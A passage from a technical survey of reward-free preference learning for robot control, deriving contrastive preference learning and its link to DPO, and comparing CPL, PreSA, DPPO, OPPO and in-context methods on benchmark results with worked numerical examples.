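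IPL also inherits the problems of partial return. In the row of seven cells, the true rewards predict that people will choose equally often between a robot that approaches the goal and one that moves away from it. If people nearly always choose the robot that approaches the goal, training has to give that robot's steps higher implicit rewards. These implicit rewards partly measure progress towards the goal, as advantages do, but the Q-function adds them up over future steps as if they were ordinary rewards. Hejna and colleagues avoid this mismatch in contrastive preference learning by using the regret preference model, which also lets them remove the Q-function.

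## Replacing the advantage with the policy: contrastive preference learning

*Contrastive preference learning* (CPL) trains only one network, the policy. Hejna and colleagues start from the regret preference model, in which a person's choice depends on the optimal advantages of the recorded actions. They replace each advantage with the log probability that the policy assigns to that action. Fitting the person's choices is then a supervised learning problem that requires no reward network, Q-function or value function.

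### Why an advantage can be a log-probability

The replacement comes from *maximum-entropy* reinforcement learning, in which the agent earns a bonus for keeping its choices varied. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(r(s_t,a_t) - \alpha\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\big)\right],$$

where the *temperature* $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. At a temperature near zero, the agent almost always takes the best action. At a higher one, it spreads its choices over several good actions.

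In a single state, the best policy maximises $\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,[Q^*(s,a) - \alpha\log\pi(a\mid s)]$, where $Q^*$ includes all later rewards and bonuses. The solution makes each probability proportional to $\exp(Q^*(s,a)/\alpha)$. The probabilities must sum to 1, which fixes the state's value at $V^*(s) = \alpha\log\sum_a \exp(Q^*(s,a)/\alpha)$ and gives

$$\pi^*(a\mid s) = e^{(Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s))/\alpha} = e^{A^*(s,a)/\alpha}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad A^*(s,a) = \alpha\log\pi^*(a\mid s).$$

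Suppose two actions have Q-values of 5 and 3, and the temperature is 1. The value of the state is $\ln(e^5+e^3) \approx 5.13$, so the advantages are $-0.13$ and $-2.13$ and the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12. The logarithm of each probability equals the corresponding advantage.

Hejna and colleagues credit this identity to work by Brian Ziebart from 2010. Their own step was to put it into the regret preference model, with the learned policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of the unknown optimal one:

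$$P(\sigma^+ \succ \sigma^-) = \frac{\exp\sum_t \gamma^t\alpha\log\pi_\theta(a_t^+\mid s_t^+)}{\exp\sum_t \gamma^t\alpha\log\pi_\theta(a_t^+\mid s_t^+) + \exp\sum_t \gamma^t\alpha\log\pi_\theta(a_t^-\mid s_t^-)}.$$

Here $\sigma^+$ is the segment the person chose and $\sigma^-$ the one they rejected. The CPL loss is $-\log P(\sigma^+\succ\sigma^-)$, averaged over the comparisons.

Learning the policy directly avoids a problem with the more obvious approach, which is to train a network to predict advantages and extract a policy from it afterwards. A function can only be an optimal advantage in this setting if $e^{A(s,a)/\alpha}$ sums to 1 over the actions in every state. A policy meets this condition automatically, but the condition is hard to enforce on a network that predicts advantages when the actions are continuous.

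Because of the same condition, CPL does not need the penalty that inverse preference learning uses to stop implicit rewards from rising together. The log-probabilities of all the actions in a state cannot rise together, because the probabilities would then sum to more than 1.

### One comparison, step by step

Suppose a person compares two segments of two steps each. In the preferred one, the robot arm closes its gripper on the drawer handle and pulls, and the current policy gives these actions probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4. In the rejected one, the arm hovers and then backs away, with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2. If the temperature and the discount factor are both 1, each exponential in the formula is simply the product of a segment's probabilities:

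$$P = \frac{0.5\times0.4}{0.5\times0.4+0.5\times0.2} = \frac{0.2}{0.3} = \frac{2}{3}, \qquad \text{loss} = -\ln\tfrac{2}{3} \approx 0.405.$$

The derivative of the loss with respect to an action's log-probability is $-1/3$ if the action was preferred and $+1/3$ if it was rejected. Training therefore makes closing the gripper and pulling more likely, and hovering and backing away less likely. If one update changes every log-probability by 0.1, the preferred actions rise to about 0.55 and 0.44 and the rejected ones fall to about 0.45 and 0.18. The predicted preference is then 0.75 and the loss 0.29.

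The factor of 1/3 is the probability the model gave to the answer the person did not choose. If the person had preferred the hovering arm, the factor would have been 2/3 and all four changes would have been in the opposite direction. Surprising answers therefore change the policy more.

With a discount factor of 1, all the actions in a segment receive the same push. If the preferred segment contains a clumsy detour, the comparison makes the detour more likely too, and only other comparisons can correct this. If both segments contain the same action in the same state, its two pushes cancel. Lowering the probability of a rejected action also shifts probability to other actions, some of which may not appear in the data, so in practice Hejna and colleagues give the rejected segment less weight.

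Robot actions are usually continuous. In the main experiments, the policy was a bell curve of fixed width centred on an action $\pi(s)$, and Hejna and colleagues used $-\lVert\pi(s)-a\rVert^2$ as the log-probability of action $a$. The loss then falls when $\pi(s)$ moves closer to the actions in the preferred segment and further from those in the rejected one.

The method's name refers to contrastive learning, which trains a model to score a correct example above incorrect ones. The loss extends to rankings of more than two segments by treating each ranking as a series of choices. Suppose the products of probabilities for three segments are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The model gives a probability of $0.2/0.4 = 1/2$ that the person ranks the first segment highest, and a probability of $0.1/0.2 = 1/2$ that they then pick the second over the third. The probability of this order is therefore $1/2 \times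 1/2 = 1/4$.

### What the convergence theorem requires

Hejna and colleagues prove that CPL recovers the person's optimal policy from an unlimited number of comparisons. This is possible because some pairs of segments differ only in their last action. For these pairs, all the other terms cancel, so how often the person prefers each segment gives the ratio between the optimal policy's probabilities for the two actions. If pulling is twice as likely as jiggling the handle and six times as likely as letting go, and there are no other actions, their probabilities must be 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

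The theorem assumes that the person's answers follow the regret model exactly, including its randomness, and that the comparisons cover every possible segment. Some policy must be able to reach every state, and the network must be able to represent the optimal policy. A bell curve of fixed width has only one peak, so it can't represent the optimal policy if, for example, passing an obstacle on the left is as good as passing it on the right. The algorithm must also know the person's discount factor. Hejna and colleagues admit that people would find this hard to communicate, and they used a value of 1 for CPL in their experiments.

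The person's regret must also match the maximum-entropy advantage, which differs from the ordinary one. Suppose ten ways of gripping the handle are equally good. The optimal policy gives each a probability of 0.1, so each has an advantage of $\alpha\ln 0.1 = -2.3\alpha$. In a state with only one good action, that action has an advantage close to zero. Ordinary regret is zero in both cases, so a person who judges by it would have no preference between the two steps. The CPL formula predicts that the person picks the step with the single good action 91% of the time at a temperature of 1, and 56% of the time at a temperature of 0.1. The squared-distance score used for the robot arm avoids this discrepancy, because the recommended action scores zero in every state.

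*Policy-labeled Preference Learning* objects that CPL scores each recorded action as if optimal behaviour followed it, an objection similar to that of Assmus and colleagues. Its alternative definition of regret, $V^*(s) - Q^\pi(s,a)$, depends on what the behaviour policy would go on to achieve.

With limited data, the theorem does not apply, but the learned policy is still optimal for some reward function. One such reward is $\alpha\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$. Under this reward, the maximum-entropy objective becomes more negative the further a policy departs from $\pi_\theta$, so $\pi_\theta$ achieves the maximum of zero. This argument holds for any policy, even an untrained one with random weights. It guarantees that the implied advantages are consistent with one another, but not that the reward is the one the person had in mind.

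### Direct Preference Optimization as the one-step case

CPL reduces to Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) when every segment has one step and both segments start from the same state. For a prompt $x$ and a complete response $y$, the optimal advantage is $r(x,y) - V^*(x)$, and $V^*(x)$ cancels when comparing two responses to the same prompt. The regret and partial-return models then agree, so it does not matter for DPO which one describes people better. One version of inverse preference learning also reduces to DPO.

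DPO also measures probabilities against a reference policy $\mu$. If the agent pays a penalty for departing from $\mu$, instead of earning a bonus for varied choices, the identity becomes $A^*(s,a) = \alpha\log(\pi^*(a\mid s)/\mu(a\mid s))$. For a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$, the loss is

$$-\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = \alpha\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\mu(y^+\mid x)} - \alpha\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\mu(y^-\mid x)}.$$

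Suppose the reference policy gives the preferred response a probability of 0.2 and the rejected one 0.1, and training raises the first to 0.3 and leaves the second unchanged. With a temperature of 1, the ratios of trained to reference probability are 1.5 and 1, and the predicted preference is $1.5/2.5 = 0.6$. Without the reference policy it would be $0.3/0.4 = 0.75$, but part of the gap between the two responses' probabilities existed before training and reflects only how common the responses were.

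Summing the log-ratios over all steps of a segment gives a version of CPL with a reference policy. Hejna and colleagues describe this version as essentially a multi-step generalisation of DPO. They tested it on robot tasks, with a reference policy learned by behaviour cloning. They also suggested using CPL for multi-turn conversations, but knew of no dataset with suitable comparisons.

### Six robot-arm tasks

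The main experiments covered six Meta-World tasks. For each one, Hejna and colleagues trained a mediocre policy, recorded 2,500 episodes and cut them into segments of 64 steps. They aimed for policies that succeeded about half the time, but the actual success rates ranged from 16% to 60%.

A program labelled the pairs by estimated regret, using the value function of an agent that had learned to succeed every time. The labels therefore fit CPL's assumption that people's preferences follow regret. They were approximate, because several theoretically equivalent ways of estimating the advantage gave different results in practice. In principle, such labels also help P-IQL, because reinforcement learning can be faster when advantages serve as rewards.

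The *dense* datasets contained 2,500 segments and a label for every possible pair, about 3.1 million comparisons, which amounts to a complete ranking. Even a person who sorted the segments efficiently and never made a mistake would have to give about 25,000 answers to produce that ranking. The *sparse* datasets contained 20,000 segments and 10,000 comparisons, with each segment used once. The networks received the positions of the arm and the objects in half the tests, and images of 64 by 64 pixels in the other half. Each cell shows CPL's success rate first and P-IQL's second, in per cent.

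| Task | Positions, dense | Positions, sparse | Images, dense | Images, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bin Picking | 80.0 / 70.6 | 83.2 / 75.0 | 80.0 / 83.7 | 78.5 / 80.0 |
| Button Press | 24.5 / 16.2 | 29.8 / 19.5 | 27.5 / 22.1 | 31.3 / 27.2 |
| Door Open | 80.0 / 69.0 | 77.9 / 79.0 | 73.6 / 68.0 | 70.2 / 74.8 |
| Drawer Open | 83.6 / 71.1 | 79.1 / 76.2 | 80.3 / 76.0 | 79.5 / 80.3 |
| Plate Slide | 61.1 / 49.6 | 56.4 / 55.5 | 57.3 / 51.2 | 61.0 / 54.8 |
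| Sweep Into | 70.4 / 60.6 | 81.2 / 73.4 | 68.3 / 67.7 | 72.0 / 72.5 |
| Average | 66.6 / 56.2 | 67.9 / 63.1 | 64.5 / 61.5 | 65.4 / 64.9 |

CPL's lead was largest with positions and dense comparisons, at about 10 percentage points, and almost disappeared with images and sparse comparisons. Images helped P-IQL more than they helped CPL. Hejna and colleagues suspect that randomly shifting the images during training, which has no equivalent for positions, improved P-IQL's value estimates.

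The rejected segments contributed to CPL's results. A policy trained to imitate all the segments, and then only the preferred ones, averaged 51.3% with positions and dense comparisons, 15 points below CPL. CPL also outperformed a policy that imitated the best 10% of episodes according to the true reward, so it did more than copy the best behaviour in the data. The online algorithm PPO, which trained on a learned reward, averaged about 60% with either set of comparisons, despite collecting 3.84 million additional steps of experience.

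Hejna and colleagues tested whether extra comparisons of the same segments help by fixing the dataset at 5,000 segments and varying the number of comparisons per segment from 2 to 16. CPL improved on every task except Plate Slide. P-IQL's performance changed less and sometimes got worse, apparently because its reward model no longer fitted the answers well. The researchers had tuned all the methods with 10,000 comparisons and kept those settings for this test, so P-IQL might have done better with further tuning.

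These success rates are the highest points on averaged learning curves, as in the Meta-World tests of inverse preference learning. The stopping point matters for CPL too, because supervised methods can overfit if trained for too long.

The savings in computation were more consistent than the gains in performance. On images, CPL had 2.1 million parameters and P-IQL had 9.6 million. Training for 200,000 steps on one graphics card took 10.2 hours for CPL and 16.5 hours for P-IQL. But CPL needs a lot of memory because its loss covers whole segments. A batch of 48 comparisons contains 6,144 images, all of which must pass through the policy before each update.

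### Learning from 100 or 500 human answers

Hejna and colleagues also tested CPL on Kim and colleagues' human comparisons of recorded walking-robot movements from the D4RL benchmark. There were only 100 answers for each medium-expert dataset and 500 for each medium-replay dataset, so the researchers first trained a separate network to predict which of two segments the person would prefer, and used its predictions to label many more pairs.

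This predictor judges complete segments and doesn't score individual state-action pairs, so it isn't a reward model in the usual sense, and CPL still counts as a direct method here. However, it brings back an extra network that must be trained first, and CPL reproduces its errors, so the savings measured on Meta-World do not fully carry over.

| Dataset | P-IQL | Preference Transformer | CPL |
|---|---|---|---|
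| Walker, medium-expert | 99.9 ± 6.2 | 110.2 ± 0.8 | 109.2 ± 0.2 |
| Walker, medium-replay | 71.6 ± 5.9 | 76.6 ± 3.2 | 48.3 ± 3.7 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 88.6 ± 3.6 | 86.7 ± 6.8 | 109.1 ± 0.7 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 60.2 ± 20.6 | 78.9 ± 10.3 | 72.4 ± 3.1 |

CPL was far ahead on one dataset and far behind on another. It averaged 84.8, compared with 80.1 for P-IQL and 88.1 for the transformer pipeline. On three of the four datasets, P-IQL scored lower here than in Hejna and Sadigh's tests, probably in part because they trained on random sub-sections of segments and this comparison did not.

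Hejna and colleagues suggest that the result on Walker medium-replay was poor because the answers in this dataset may not follow the regret model. Kim and colleagues had told them that one person labelled it according to rules planned in advance. The experiment doesn't test this explanation. If it is correct, CPL's performance depends heavily on how the labeller approaches the task, which a project may not be able to control.

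### Adding safety labels

Other researchers have adopted CPL because it avoids reinforcement learning. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) uses it as a supervised alternative to fitting a reward. *Preference-based Policy Optimization from Sparse-reward Offline Dataset* bases its approach on CPL to handle data with few rewards, where value estimates can be too high in situations the data rarely cover.

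A comparison between two segments doesn't show whether either was acceptable. A person may prefer a car that crosses an intersection quickly and still consider the manoeuvre unsafe. In *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026) therefore collect both comparisons of how well segments perform the task and a label of "safe" or "unsafe" for every segment. Their method, PreSA, learns from both without a reward model or a model of safety costs.

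PreSA first trains a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ by behaviour cloning. It then gives each segment a score based on how much more likely the new policy is to take the recorded actions, and converts the score into a predicted probability that the segment is safe:

$$\psi(\sigma) = \sum_t \gamma^t\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}, \qquad P(\text{safe}\mid\sigma) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\psi(\sigma)-z)}},$$

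where $\beta$ is a scaling factor and $z$ is the average score of all segments. Training minimises the CPL loss with the reference policy, on the condition that the average probability given to the correct safety labels is at least $\delta$. An automatically adjusted weight, the *Lagrange multiplier*, grows while the policy fails this condition and shrinks once the policy meets it.

Suppose $\delta$ is 0.95, the value used for some of the tasks. A safe segment reaches this probability if its score is about 3 above the average, and an unsafe one if its score is about 3 below. If the quick crossing scores 1 above the average, its "unsafe" label has a probability of only 0.27. The safety condition then pushes the policy away from the actions in that crossing, while the comparison pushes it towards them.

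The condition concerns how well the policy's probabilities separate the labelled segments, and does not directly limit how often the policy causes an accident. Gong and colleagues prove that this separation should carry over to new segments if there are enough labels, and present this as assurance that the policy will remain safe when deployed. But the proof assumes that the new segments come from the same source as the training data, whereas a new policy may enter situations missing from that data.

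PreSA kept the average safety cost below the limit on 31 of 38 simulated tasks, with 10,000 computer-labelled pairs for each task. A two-stage method that learned separate reward and cost models did so on only 11, but earned more reward on average in all three groups of tasks. In the largest group, SafetyGym, PreSA's average cost was below the limit of 1 on the ten tasks chosen for the main results, but 1.23 across all 21. Imitating only the trajectories known to be safe earned more reward than PreSA in that group and had an average cost of 0.75, but it required the true costs.

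The program in these tests chose the segment with the higher total reward, even though the CPL loss assumes that preferences depend on regret. Gong and colleagues justify this by noting that rewards and optimal advantages lead to the same optimal policy, but the two can produce different comparisons between segments, as the example of the robot in the row of seven cells shows.

Comparisons of unsafe behaviour were still useful alongside safety labels. When Gong and colleagues removed every pair in which the preferred segment was unsafe, the average reward on eight tasks fell from 0.41 to 0.05 and the average cost rose from 0.81 to 1.77. On the same tasks, the average cost was 2.01 when training with 100 pairs and 0.84 with 2,000.

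A smaller experiment compared PreSA with ordinary CPL on two simulated driving tasks, using human feedback. CPL was trained on "general preferences", for which people weighed task performance and safety together. Human evaluators judged 87% of PreSA's trajectories at an intersection to be safe, compared with 80% for CPL. For a U-turn, the figures were 83% and 73%. If each figure covers ten trajectories from each of three training runs, these gaps amount to two or three trajectories per task. PreSA also received two safety labels with every comparison, so its advantage may come from more feedback as well as from keeping the two kinds of feedback separate.

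## Scoring segments by distance or by a learned context

Contrastive preference learning assumes that people judge how far a segment's actions depart from optimal ones. Two other methods from 2023 use the looser idea that a good policy should behave more like the segments people chose than like the ones they rejected. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization* (DPPO) measures similarity as a distance between actions, while *offline preference-guided policy optimization* (OPPO) maps whole trajectories to points in a learned space and searches for the best point. A method from February 2026 uses a transformer trained on many related tasks, which takes the comparisons as input and adapts to a new task without further training.

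### Moving actions closer to the preferred segment

An, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*, first define how far a policy is from a recorded segment. In each of the segment's $n$ states, they measure the distance between the recorded action and the action $\tilde a$ that the policy would choose, and then take the average:

$$d(\pi,\sigma) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_t \mathbb{E}_{\tilde a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)}\big[\lVert \tilde a - a_t\rVert\big].$$

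Wilson and colleagues also used distances to a policy, but had to simulate whole trajectories to calculate them. DPPO needs only the policy's actions in states already in the data.

For a preferred segment $\sigma^+$ and a rejected segment $\sigma^-$, the loss is

$$-\log\frac{e^{-d(\pi,\sigma^+)}}{e^{-d(\pi,\sigma^+)}+e^{-\lambda d(\pi,\sigma^-)}}.$$

Suppose the policy is at a distance of 0.5 from the preferred segment and 1.5 from the rejected one. With $\lambda = 1$, the loss is 0.31. If both distances grow by 1, the loss stays the same, although the policy has moved away from the preferred segment. Setting $\lambda$ below 1 corrects this. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the same change raises the loss from 0.58 to 0.83, which penalizes the move.

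Hejna and colleagues use a similar loss for robot arms. It also compares distances and gives the rejected segment less weight, but it squares the distances, so a single very different action counts for more. An and colleagues base their loss on contrastive learning instead of a model of how people choose, and they do not prove that the policy converges to the person's optimal one.

### Is the preference predictor a reward model?

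A few hundred human preference labels cover only a small part of a dataset, so DPPO first trains a *preference predictor* on them, then uses it to label more segment pairs for training the policy. Hejna and colleagues also labeled extra pairs this way in their tests with human preferences.

The predictor's loss includes a penalty of $(\hat P - 0.5)^2$ for pairs of overlapping segments from the same trajectory, where $\hat P$ is the predicted chance that a person prefers one to the other. Without this penalty, the predictor sometimes strongly favoured one of two almost identical segments. DPPO does not take into account how confident the predictor is, so a predicted preference of 51% has the same effect on the policy as one of 99%. An and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and add that their method does not model errors in human answers.

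DPPO's predictor scores whole segments, like the one Hejna and colleagues used, so DPPO counts as a direct method for control tasks. Kim and colleagues' transformer had to produce a reward for every step so that IQL could use it, and An and colleagues removed this requirement with DPPO. DPPO still has two training stages, but it doesn't need networks to estimate values.

When a whole response counts as one action, a segment's score is no different from a step's reward. In a small language-model experiment, An and colleagues used the same predictor for DPPO and for the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO, which used the predictor's score as its reward. DPPO therefore replaced only the reinforcement learning. Human raters preferred the DPPO model's response to the original model's in 69.7% of 300 trials, compared with 66.7% for PPO, a difference of nine trials.

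### Strong results on one benchmark, weak ones on another

An and colleagues tested DPPO with 100 to 500 human answers per dataset. The main baseline was Kim and colleagues' Preference Transformer, followed by IQL or CQL, another offline algorithm. The table shows average scores on a scale where 100 usually matches an expert.

| Tasks | DPPO | Transformer + IQL | Transformer + CQL | IQL with true rewards |
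|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking robots (six datasets) | 78.8 | 67.8 | 62.2 | 82.7 |
| Robot hand turning a pen (two) | 75.7 | 48.0 | 25.0 | 52.6 |
| Robot arm in a kitchen (two) | 51.0 | 44.1 | 13.2 | 54.7 |

DPPO's largest lead was on the pen task, where it also beat IQL with the true rewards, so the reward model cannot be the main problem there. An and colleagues suspect that value estimates become unreliable when actions have many dimensions, and the robot hand's actions have 24. On the kitchen tasks, adding the penalty for overlapping segments to the baseline raised its average from 44.1 to 49.4, which removed most of DPPO's lead.

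DPPO's lead on the walking tasks depends on a weak baseline. On the four Hopper and Walker datasets, DPPO averaged 85.0, while An and colleagues' run of the transformer pipeline averaged about 70. Kim and colleagues had reported 83.7 for that pipeline on the same datasets, and Hejna and Sadigh's tuned two-stage baseline averaged 87.8. An and colleagues used only 100 of the 500 available answers for one Walker dataset, which may account for part of the difference.

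DPPO did much worse in an independent test. Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, built new Meta-World datasets on which an agent could not succeed with incorrect rewards. With 500 computer-generated comparisons, DPPO's success rate averaged 15% over eight tasks, compared with 24% for inverse preference learning and 40% for a plain reward model followed by IQL. On Drawer Open, DPPO succeeded in 35.9% of trials and the plain reward model with IQL in 98.1%. Doubling the number of comparisons raised DPPO's average by less than one percentage point. Taranovic and colleagues also measured low success rates on Drawer Open, 9% with 50 comparisons and 13% with 500. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) ranks DPPO last of five methods, but it reuses the DPPO scores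 from Choi and colleagues rather than testing DPPO again.

The data may explain these failures. Choi and colleagues took their trajectories from agents that were still learning, so many pairs probably contain two poor segments. DPPO pulls the policy towards the better of the two, even if neither shows how to open the drawer. It has no value function to connect a useful action in one trajectory with a success in another. Besides human preference labels, DPPO therefore needs a large set of unlabelled trajectories that contains enough good behaviour to copy.

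### Searching for the best context

In *Beyond Reward*, Kang, Shi and colleagues (2023) argue that a reward model is an *information bottleneck*, because the policy learns about the task only through one number per step. Suppose pulling the drawer helps only if the arm has already pressed a release button, and the state does not show whether it has. The value of a pull then depends on whether the button was pressed earlier, and a reward based only on the current state and action cannot capture that.

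Their method, OPPO, describes each trajectory $\tau$ with a *context* $z$, a vector of 8 or 16 numbers. An encoder $I_\theta$ reads the trajectory and produces the context, and a policy $\pi(a\mid s,z)$ learns to reproduce the trajectory from it. The objective is to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{HIM}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(I_\theta(\tau), I_\theta(\tau_z)) + \ell(\tau,\tau_z)\big], \qquad z = I_\theta(\tau),$$

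where $\tau_z$ is the trajectory that the policy produces with context $z$, and $\ell$ is the mean squared error. HIM stands for hindsight information matching, since the context describes a trajectory after it has happened. The agent cannot run its policy in the offline setting, so in practice the policy learns by predicting the recorded actions. This part needs no preferences.

The comparisons determine which context to use. OPPO learns a vector $z^*$ for the best behaviour by minimising

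$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PM}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\max\big(\lVert z^*-z^+\rVert - \lVert z^*-z^-\rVert + m,\; 0\big)\big],$$

where $z^+$ and $z^-$ are the contexts of the preferred and rejected trajectories and the margin $m$ is 1. If $z^*$ is at a distance of 2 from the preferred context and 2.5 from the rejected one, the loss is 0.5. Training moves $z^*$ towards the preferred context and away from the rejected one, and also adjusts the encoder, until the preferred context is closer by at least 1. The algorithm alternates between the two objectives, with an extra term that limits the length of the contexts. To act, the agent runs the policy with $z$ fixed at $z^*$.

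OPPO's preference objective still scores each trajectory by a single number, its distance from $z^*$. A choice between two trajectories gives at most one bit of information, and the rest of the detail in a context comes from learning to reproduce trajectories. If the argument is right, OPPO's advantage is that the policy receives a description of a whole behaviour instead of a separate score for each step.

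### What OPPO's experiments show

Kang and colleagues tested OPPO on nine D4RL walking datasets with 50,000 computer-generated comparisons. They compared it with Decision Transformer, which learns to predict actions for a requested return. OPPO averaged 79.7. Decision Transformer averaged 79.4 with the true rewards and 75.9 with a learned reward model, and behaviour cloning averaged 47.7. OPPO's entire lead over the learned-reward version came from the three Hopper datasets. Its near tie with the true-reward version suggests that single-number rewards did not seriously limit performance on these tasks, where the true reward does not depend on earlier events.

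OPPO's average score fell from 79.7 to 64.7 when the policy received the context of the highest-return recorded trajectory instead of the learned context $z^*$. However, $z^*$ was not always close to the context of expert behaviour. On one Walker dataset, more than three-quarters of the recorded trajectories had contexts closer to $z^*$ than an expert trajectory's was, yet OPPO still scored 71.7.

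OPPO did better on Kim and colleagues' human answers. Over the same eight datasets that Hejna and Sadigh used, it averaged 92.2, compared with 83.7 for their tuned two-stage baseline and 79.2 for both inverse preference learning and the transformer pipeline. Its largest lead over the tuned baseline was on moving a can with data from mixed operators, where it succeeded in 86.7% of trials and the baseline in 53.6%. Kang and colleagues did not test a similar transformer policy with a learned reward on the human answers, so part of OPPO's lead may come from its policy architecture. OPPO's scores also differed when the number of answers was the same. On Hopper medium-replay, it scored 93.1 with 500 human answers but 68.5 with 500 computer-generated ones, and the second score varied widely between runs.

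OPPO depends on the range of behaviour in its data because its policy trains only on recorded trajectories. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, it scored 89.6 when half the data came from an expert. It scored 43.4, almost the same as behaviour cloning, when all the data came from a mediocre policy.

### Adapting to a new task from comparisons

DPPO and OPPO need retraining for every new task. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (Dong, He and colleagues, 2026) instead trains one transformer on many tasks, then gives it comparisons from a new task as part of its input. The transformer's weights stay fixed, so it has to infer the goal from the comparisons. This approach, called *in-context preference-based reinforcement learning*, has a step-wise and a trajectory-level form.

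In the step-wise form, the input $D$ is a series of states, each with two possible actions and a label for the better one. For a preferred action $a^+$ and a rejected action $a^-$, training maximises

$$\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}, \qquad x = \beta\big(\log\pi_\theta(a^+\mid s,D) - \lambda\log\pi_\theta(a^-\mid s,D)\big).$$

Apart from the input $D$ and the weight $\lambda$, this is the one-step case of contrastive preference learning. With $\lambda = 1$, probabilities of 0.02 for the preferred action and 0.01 for the rejected one fit an answer as well as 0.6 and 0.3, although the first pair leaves most of the probability on other actions. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\beta = 1$, the score before taking the logarithm is 0.17 for the first pair and 0.52 for the second, so training favours the second, which makes the preferred action likely.

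In the trajectory-level form, each label marks the better of two complete trajectories. Dong and colleagues fit a reward estimator $R_\psi(s,a\mid D)$ to these labels with the Bradley-Terry model, use it to assign a reward to every step, and train a policy on the result. This is a two-stage pipeline with a reward model that adapts to its input, so only the step-wise form is a direct method. Dong and colleagues still call their approach reward-free because the learner never sees the true reward.

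The experiments used two tasks. In DarkRoom, an agent has to find a hidden goal on a ten-by-ten grid, with 80 goals for training and 20 for testing. In Reach, a Meta-World robot arm moves to a target position, with 45 targets for training and 5 for testing. The main baseline, Decision-Pretrained Transformer, trained with true rewards and optimal actions. It generally did best in DarkRoom, but the step-wise method matched it when the comparisons in the input came from good behaviour. On Reach, the step-wise method did better than the baseline. The trajectory-level method gave weaker results, but on Reach it beat an ordinary reinforcement learning agent that trained on each test target for 1,000 episodes.

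The DarkRoom result is clearer evidence than the Reach result that the transformer learns from the comparisons. Dong and colleagues list the target position among the agent's observations in Reach, so the agent could move to the target without using the comparisons. In both experiments, each new task was only a new goal in a familiar setting.

The method uses few comparisons for a new task but a very large number during training. A single step-wise DarkRoom example can contain 100 comparisons, so 1,000 examples for each of 80 training tasks can contain up to 8 million. The trajectory-level form used 5,000 labelled pairs per task, or 400,000 in total. A program generated all of these labels from the true rewards or the optimal advantages. Dong and colleagues suggest using language models as cheaper judges. In a trial, GPT-4.1 labelled all 100 DarkRoom pairs correctly with the help of a short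 program that counted visits to the goal, while several smaller models miscounted. The prompt gave the model the goal's location. A goal is easy to specify in a grid, but much harder to specify for the kinds of behaviour that lead people to use comparisons.

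## What a fixed set of comparisons leaves undetermined

Many different policies can fit the same comparisons equally well. A fixed dataset contains no evidence about actions that nobody judged, and a judgment about a whole segment does not show which step determined it. The dataset may also omit which policy produced each segment, even though the meaning of a judgment can depend on that policy.

### Probability that moves to unseen actions

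In the earlier drawer comparison for contrastive preference learning (CPL), the policy gave the preferred actions probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4 and the rejected ones 0.5 and 0.2, for a loss of 0.405. Suppose all four probabilities fall tenfold, to 0.05, 0.04, 0.05 and 0.02. The products for the two segments become 0.002 and 0.001, so the predicted preference is still 2/3 and the loss is still 0.405. But because the probabilities in each state must sum to 1, the state where pulling fell from 0.4 to 0.04 now has a probability of 0.96 shared among other actions. Nobody has judged any of those actions, and one may drive the gripper into the cabinet.

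The probabilities of all the actions in a state must sum to one, so they cannot all rise at once, but those of the judged actions can all fall.

Hejna and colleagues describe the general problem with a vector $x_i$ for each comparison, which has one entry for every state-action pair. The entry is $\gamma^t$ if the pair occurs at step $t$ of the preferred segment, $-\gamma^t$ if it occurs at step $t$ of the rejected one, and 0 otherwise. If $\log\pi$ is the list of all the policy's log-probabilities, the CPL loss is

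$$-\sum_i \log\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha\,x_i\cdot\log\pi}}.$$

Stacking the vectors as rows gives a matrix $X$. The changes to $\log\pi$ that $X$ maps to zero form the *null space* of $X$. They don't alter any of the predictions, so the loss stays the same. In the drawer example, the vector has entries 1, 1, −1 and −1 for the four judged actions. The tenfold reduction subtracts 2.3 from each action's log-probability, so the four changes cancel.

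A task with 10 states and 3 actions has 30 log-probabilities. The ten sum-to-one conditions and 12 comparisons can fix at most 22 of them, so the policy can still vary in at least eight independent ways. Robot tasks have far more state-action pairs than comparisons, and comparisons that reuse segments narrow down the policy less than the same number of comparisons between new segments. The 3.1 million comparisons in CPL's dense datasets covered 2,500 segments. Each comparison concerns the difference between two segment totals, and 2,499 of these differences determine the rest. The 10,000 sparse comparisons each used two new segments, so they could provide 10,000 independent differences. This may help explain why CPL did about equally well with both.

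Hejna and colleagues' smallest example has one state and three actions, which could be pulling, jiggling and lifting the handle. If people compare only pulling with jiggling and choose each equally often, a policy that gives the three actions probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 minimises the loss. So does one that gives them 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, which lifts the handle most of the time. If people always choose pulling, the loss keeps falling as the probability of pulling grows relative to that of jiggling, so no finite advantages fit the answers best.

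P-IQL is less exposed to this problem because its policy imitates recorded actions, each with a positive weight. A poor action gets a small weight, but the loss never directly lowers its probability. CPL's loss does, which shifts probability to other actions.

### Giving the rejected segment less weight

Hejna and colleagues adapted their remedy from An and colleagues' DPPO. They multiply the rejected segment's score by a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, so that the loss becomes

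$$-\log\frac{e^{S^+}}{e^{S^+}+e^{\lambda S^-}}, \qquad S=\sum_t\gamma^t\alpha\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t).$$

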